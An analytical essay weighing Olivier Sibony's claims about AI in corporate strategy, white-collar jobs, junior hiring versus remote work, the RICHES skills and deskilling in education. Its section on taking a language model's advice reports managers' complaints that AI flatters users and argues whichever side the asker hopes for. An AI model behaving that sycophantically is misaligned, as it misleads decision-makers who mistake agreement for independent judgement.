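Sibony's claim that AI "does not create questions" is hard to accept as it stands. Csaszar and colleagues asked GPT-4 what could make business schools obsolete, and it named three plausible threats, including AI that teaches better than the schools do. When asked to attack a plan for a school with a billion-dollar gift, it produced 15 objections. Any of these could become a question for the school's board. Somebody still had to decide that the future of business schools was worth asking about, and the board would have to choose which of the 15 objections to pursue. This leaves people with an important role, though a narrower one than inventing the questions.

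Gans offers a reason why Sibony might be right about winning support. He uses Harvard researcher Eric Van den Steen's definition of a strategy as the smallest set of choices that gives enough guidance to align all the others. If the furniture chain commits to small city-centre shops in Poland, its buyers can order smaller sofas and its property team can stop looking at retail parks, but they will do so only if they believe the plan will last. A strategy therefore creates value both by being a good choice and by getting everybody to act on it. An AI with the better plan may lose the second kind of value if nobody trusts it.

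Gans proposes giving AI formal authority over some decisions where people disagree, under human oversight that loosens as the AI builds a track record. He wouldn't do this for a decision such as entering a new country, where the evidence is ambiguous and a track record is slow to build. His argument is a theoretical model that assumes people find AI less convincing on such questions.

According to HEC Paris, Cathy Yang, Xitong Li and Sangseok You found that people trust AI advice more than human guidance, even when they know that it is flawed. If directors do the same, Sibony is wrong to think that AI can't persuade people to accept a decision, and the danger is that it will persuade them too easily. The finding also complicates his message to Berbon that people will have to accept trusting AI. Some of them may already trust it too much, and warning them that its advice is unreliable may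 not stop them.

Colleagues can also support a plan because they helped make it. Barféty reports a 2025 experiment, again by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which one person with AI produced better solutions than a team without it, and only slightly worse ones than a team with it. A manager who sees that result may well write the Polish plan alone. She would save her colleagues' time, but they would have no chance to argue about the plan before carrying it out.

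Sibony's position is strongest on responsibility, because that argument doesn't depend on what AI can do. If the Polish shops fail, the board can dismiss the chief executive who chose to open them, but it has no comparable way to hold a language model accountable, however good the model's advice was.

### Taking advice from a language model

In the interview with Yeranossian, Sibony's main warning about taking AI's advice is that people may blame the AI for the outcome. Others have warned that AI may give unstable answers, flatter its users and give rivals similar advice.

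Barféty points out that a model gives different answers when asked the same question several times. This is a problem for strategic decisions because executives may ask only once. Suppose the chain's managers ask a model ten times, in varied wording, whether to enter Poland, and it recommends entry six times. That is weak support for entry, but if they had asked only once, they could have received a confident five-page case for going ahead.

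The wording of a question may also reveal what the person asking hopes to hear. Managers in Barféty's discussion groups said AI was too eager to please, and one engineer called its "false friendship" a trap. Barféty also notes that AI easily produces an argument for either side. An executive who writes that Poland is a great opportunity may receive good reasons to agree and mistake them for a second opinion.

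Csaszar and colleagues, who are more hopeful, suggest using a language model as a devil's advocate because it has no social inhibitions about contradicting a chief executive. The 15 objections to the business school's plan show that this can help, but the researchers had asked the model for objections. It would have produced a case in favour just as easily. Executives could ask for both cases without revealing their preference and compare the evidence in each, but they would still have to weigh it themselves.

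It is harder for a company to notice when its rivals are getting similar advice. Barféty quotes a manager who fears that everybody will end up at "the same point" and forget the side roads, where the more creative ideas often are. Jay Barney and colleagues argue that a tool every company can buy gives none of them a lasting advantage. Csaszar answers that the internet was also becoming available to everyone in 1995, and Amazon and Google used it to build businesses that others hadn't imagined. His example shows that a firm can gain from a common tool by doing something unusual with it, but it is less reassuring for firms that all ask the tool the same question.

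An insurer wants its claims adjusters to agree, but competing companies are often better off when their strategies differ. If two rivals act on the same advice and open in Poland in the same year, the French chain might win 3% of the market instead of 5%, which would turn its planned €2 million profit into a €4 million loss.

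## Jobs, education and the skills he expects to stay human

If AI can answer most questions that have a right answer, companies may need fewer of the graduates they now hire to answer them, but Sibony doubts that this will happen soon. He told Yeranossian that most studies of AI and white-collar work list the activities in a job, estimate how much of each AI could do, and wrongly conclude that the same share of the work will disappear.

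### Junior work at McKinsey

His counterexample is his first project as a junior consultant in the early 1990s. He phoned electrical wholesalers until one agreed to see him, crossed the country by train and spent 45 minutes with the manager, mostly to find out how many people worked there. He did his sums on a pocket calculator, sketched charts that specialists turned into slides, and stuck on the page numbers by hand, exactly one centimetre from the corner. After three months, the team had sorted the wholesalers into large, medium and small.

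Sibony says that someone watching him work in 1990 could have predicted that Word, Excel and PowerPoint would eliminate 95% of what he did, and that the internet brought that to 99%. Yet he says McKinsey ended up with 20 times as many junior consultants. Each could do more for a client, so advice became better value and clients bought more of it.

Cheaper work can't be the whole explanation. If software removes 99% of the work in a project, one consultant can do 100 times as many projects, and 20 times as many consultants can do 2,000 times as many. Nobody wanted 2,000 times as many surveys of electrical wholesalers, so most of the new consultants must have been doing things that juniors hadn't done before. PowerPoint could also do much of the job of the specialists who drew the slides, and Sibony doesn't say how many of them McKinsey kept.

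He also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who predicted that AI would soon read X-rays better than radiologists and said we should stop training them. Sibony thinks Hinton was right about AI's ability to read X-rays, but says we need more radiologists because they still talk to patients and work out with colleagues what a scan means for the patient as a whole. Unlike the McKinsey juniors, who moved on to new work, the radiologists kept the part of their old job that AI didn't do.

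Sibony distinguishes this from the familiar argument that new industries absorb the workers whom old ones shed, because he expects more jobs in existing organisations too. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a report from his former employer, fits the familiar argument better. It estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces, but that roughly 11 million workers may have to change occupation. Much of the growth would be in healthcare, construction and management, and much of the decline in office support.

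### When cheaper work creates jobs

Sibony concedes that his argument works only if demand is elastic, meaning that customers buy a lot more when the price falls. Economists measure this by the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price drops by 1%.

A hypothetical firm has 50 consultants who each work 2,000 hours a year, and it sells 100 projects a year of 1,000 hours each. AI then halves the hours per project, and the firm halves its price. If the price elasticity of demand is *e*, the firm sells 2^*e* times as many projects and needs 2^*e* / 2 times as many consultants.

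| Elasticity | Projects sold | Consultants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 141 | 35 |
| 1 | 200 | 50 |
| 1.5 | 283 | 71 |

The firm adds jobs only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Sibony's example of inelastic demand is the translation of user manuals. An electronics company needs manuals only for the products it sells, so it won't buy more translation just because translation gets cheaper. He says an insurer could also automate much of its claims processing and lay off the staff.

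The firm needs even more elastic demand if its price falls by less than its hours. If consultants' time makes up only half the price, halving that time cuts the price by a quarter. The firm must still sell twice as much work to keep all 50 people, which requires an elasticity of about 2.4.

According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Rough time for office workers* (2026), finance, insurance, information and professional services in the US have been losing jobs since late 2022 while their output has kept growing. Demand in these sectors has therefore grown more slowly than output per worker. Some of the job losses are due to overhiring during the pandemic, so the figures aren't a clean test of AI's effect on jobs.

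The table is also based on the assumption that each project still needs 500 hours of human work. Excel couldn't do the more valuable work that McKinsey's juniors moved on to, but a language model may be able to do much of it. Extra demand creates few jobs if AI can meet it with little human work.

Even where demand is inelastic, Sibony doubts that companies will cut jobs quickly. In survey after survey, managers say they use AI enthusiastically but see no financial benefit. He thinks this is because AI lets two employees go home at four instead of five, while the company still pays both salaries. Even in a team of three, saving an hour each adds up to far less than one person's working day. A company would have to reorganise the work to turn those hours into money, and Sibony's former clients often turned down much easier savings because they meant laying people off.

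But a company can save money without laying anybody off. If 20 of its 200 employees leave in a year and it replaces only ten, it has cut 5% of its jobs. An executive's reluctance to fire people protects current employees but not the graduates who would have filled the other ten jobs.

### AI or working from home?

Sibony accepts that companies are hiring fewer graduates. He thinks some of them use AI as an excuse, and that the economy and working from home are the more likely causes. On working from home, he relied on new research that he didn't name and called "not yet compelling, but pretty suggestive". It was probably *The Broken Ladder* by Lambert and Schindler (2026), a working paper dated the month before the interview.

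The two economists analysed 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The share of new hires who were junior fell 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in all four countries. The fall was steepest in occupations whose tasks AI could do, so earlier studies attributed the fall to AI. But those are largely the occupations that people can do from home. The ranking of occupations by exposure to AI and the ranking by suitability for remote work have a correlation of 0.77. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

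Lambert and Schindler therefore put both measures into the same calculation, which in effect compares jobs that are equally suited to home working but differ in their exposure to AI, and vice versa. When they compared occupations within states, an extra standard deviation of AI exposure, taken alone, was associated with a fall of 1.34 points in the junior share. Once they allowed for home working, this shrank to 0.41. The figure for home working shrank less, from 1.69 to 1.42, once they allowed for AI exposure. They suggest that managers find it harder to supervise and teach beginners at a distance.

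Sibony described the research as being about companies that use AI, but the paper measures how much of an occupation's work AI could do. Its authors had no data on actual AI use at that scale. They did have data on actual home working, and firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021–22 later hired a smaller share of juniors. When two possible causes are compared, the one measured less accurately can appear weaker than it is. The authors simulated this and found that random error in the AI measure was very unlikely to explain their result, though a measure that systematically misses which firms adopted AI would be a different problem.

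A second paper supports the same conclusion. In *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined*, Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026) estimate that remote work can explain 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young US graduates. Their data end in 2024, and the Miami Herald (2026) quotes their warning that AI may play "a more primary role" from now on.

The best-known evidence against Sibony comes from US payroll records. As Lambert and Schindler report, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. That figure allows for anything that affected a whole firm, such as a bad year. It doesn't fully rule out home working as a cause, because a firm's software developers can work from home and its receptionists can't. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger avoided the exposure measure by looking at firms that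 advertised for people to integrate generative AI into their work. Junior employment fell at those firms, mainly because they hired more slowly. In Denmark, however, Humlum and Vestergaard matched surveys of AI use with official records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release.

The timing supports Sibony on the early part of the decline. The junior share was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT appeared, and only 5.4% of US firms had adopted AI by early 2024, according to *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* in the newsletter Forked Lightning. The newsletter argues that remote work first made companies put their routines into tickets, shared documents and message threads, and that AI could then take over tasks that existed in that form. If so, part of AI's effect depends on the earlier shift to remote work,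 and the decline can't be divided cleanly between the two causes.

Newer figures are more consistent with AI reducing junior hiring. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, describe a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–26 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. But many of the industries that use AI widely probably have a lot of remote work, which could also explain the difference.

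The report's headline number is weaker evidence about the cause. The US has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict, mostly because employers didn't hire people in the first place. The researchers say higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may have contributed. The size of the gap also depends on the choice of trend. Levanon's *Three Million Missing Jobs* extends the growth of 2015 to 2019 for a similar group of industries and finds a shortfall twice as large.

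Sibony's claim is therefore well supported for the years up to 2025. Nobody has yet separated the two causes for 2026, and AI's share of the decline has probably grown.

### Six skills

Sibony's advice to students is to learn what AI can't do and, he believes, will never be able to do. He names six such things, whose initials spell RICHES:

- Relationships: AI will flood buyers with sales emails that another AI deletes, so they will buy from somebody they know and can phone.
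- Initiative: AI can tell you that a business is a good idea, but somebody else has to start it, win people over and take responsibility.
- Curiosity: AI answers whatever people ask, which makes it more valuable to think of a better question. Sibony calls this one of his own weak points.
- Human skills: AI can prescribe press-ups, but people do them because they don't want to disappoint a coach who cares. He also thinks no AI can sense that a meeting is unhappy with the decision it is about to take.
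- Ethics: somebody has to know when using AI would be wrong, even if the company wants it, and answer for the results.
- Common sense: AI could have written the emails for one of his talks, but the organiser taped down the projector cable so that he wouldn't trip over it.

He adds that he could be "completely wrong on any and all of those dimensions". His predictions are probably safest where they depend on what people will accept. A buyer may still prefer a person she knows, however good the machines become, and a board will still want somebody to hold responsible. It is riskier to say that machines will "never" tape down cables or notice unhappy faces, because engineers can work on those abilities.

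A skill can also stay human but support very few jobs. If AI did 95% of a conference organiser's work, one organiser could in principle run 20 conferences, and the number of organisers would again depend on the elasticity of demand, or how many more conferences people wanted. Sibony also admits that in the short term, relationships favour people who already have them. This is a further difficulty for graduates, because many people start to build relationships in their first job.

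### Can AI find its own questions?

The claim about curiosity is the easiest of the six to test. GPT-4 could already raise objections that a board hadn't thought of, but it did so because researchers asked it to. A 2026 search for new enzymes is harder to reconcile with Sibony's claim.

In September, Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does.

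Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic had told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team can't read them (2026, *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*).

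How this case bears on Sibony's claim depends on how narrow the instructions were. If people told the agents which family of enzymes to examine and what would count as unusual, then people supplied the question and the agents did an enormous search. If the instruction was closer to "find something new", the agents must have come up with hundreds of smaller questions themselves, such as whether an odd stretch of DNA next to a known gene was worth a closer look. Much of a working scientist's curiosity goes into questions of that size. The dispute does not settle which of these happened.

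Even in the version most favourable to Claude, people decide to look for enzymes in the first place. But a laboratory needs far fewer people to choose what is worth knowing than to pursue the questions that follow.

### Which skills should schools protect?

Schools and universities mostly debate how to stop students from cheating with AI. Sibony would rather they ask whether they are teaching the right things if free software can do in three seconds what an exam tests. He accepts that six-year-olds should still learn to write and count, but he is less sure about accounting tests in business schools.

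He has no doubt that some skills will fade, as many already have. Few people can work out a square root by hand or light a fire without matches. Google Maps has weakened his sense of direction, which hardly matters to him but would matter to a hiker or a marine behind enemy lines. So he thinks schools should decide which skills are essential, for whom and when, instead of defending everything that used to be difficult. He says he has no ready solution. He thinks management schools do slightly better than engineering schools because their students run projects and associations, but even they rarely teach or test the ability to build relationships.

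The square root is a comforting example because a calculator gets it right, so nobody needs the old skill to check the answer. Language models still give wrong answers in a confident tone. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, uses the term "cognitive debt" for the loss that builds up while people rely on AI for thinking they should still be learning to do. That loss may show only when they have to work without AI.

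Studies have begun to find such losses. For *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues gave Turkish high-school students GPT-4 for maths practice. On a later exam without it, the students scored 17% lower than classmates who had never had it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints largely avoided this harm, which suggests that schools can protect a skill without banning the tool.

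Experts can lose skills as well. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors whose clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. Before the AI was introduced, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of those performed without it. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But if the doctors had become less observant, they would also have become worse at noticing growths the AI missed.

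Sibony's test of "for whom, and when" can deal with this if schools apply it to everybody who will have to check AI's work, a large group that includes many of his accounting students. He wants managers to answer for decisions they make with AI, but a finance director who never learned accounting can't tell when a model has put a cost in the wrong year.

Schools can teach only part of that expertise. People learn much of the rest in junior jobs, where they do routine work beside somebody who corrects it. In an invented example, a trainee costs a firm €60,000 in senior colleagues' time, brings in €40,000 through routine work, and is worth another €30,000 later, after allowing for the chance that a rival hires her away, so the firm gains €10,000 by hiring her. If AI does the routine work for almost nothing, the firm loses €30,000 on her and has a good reason not to hire her, even if ten years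 later it will be short of people who can check the AI.
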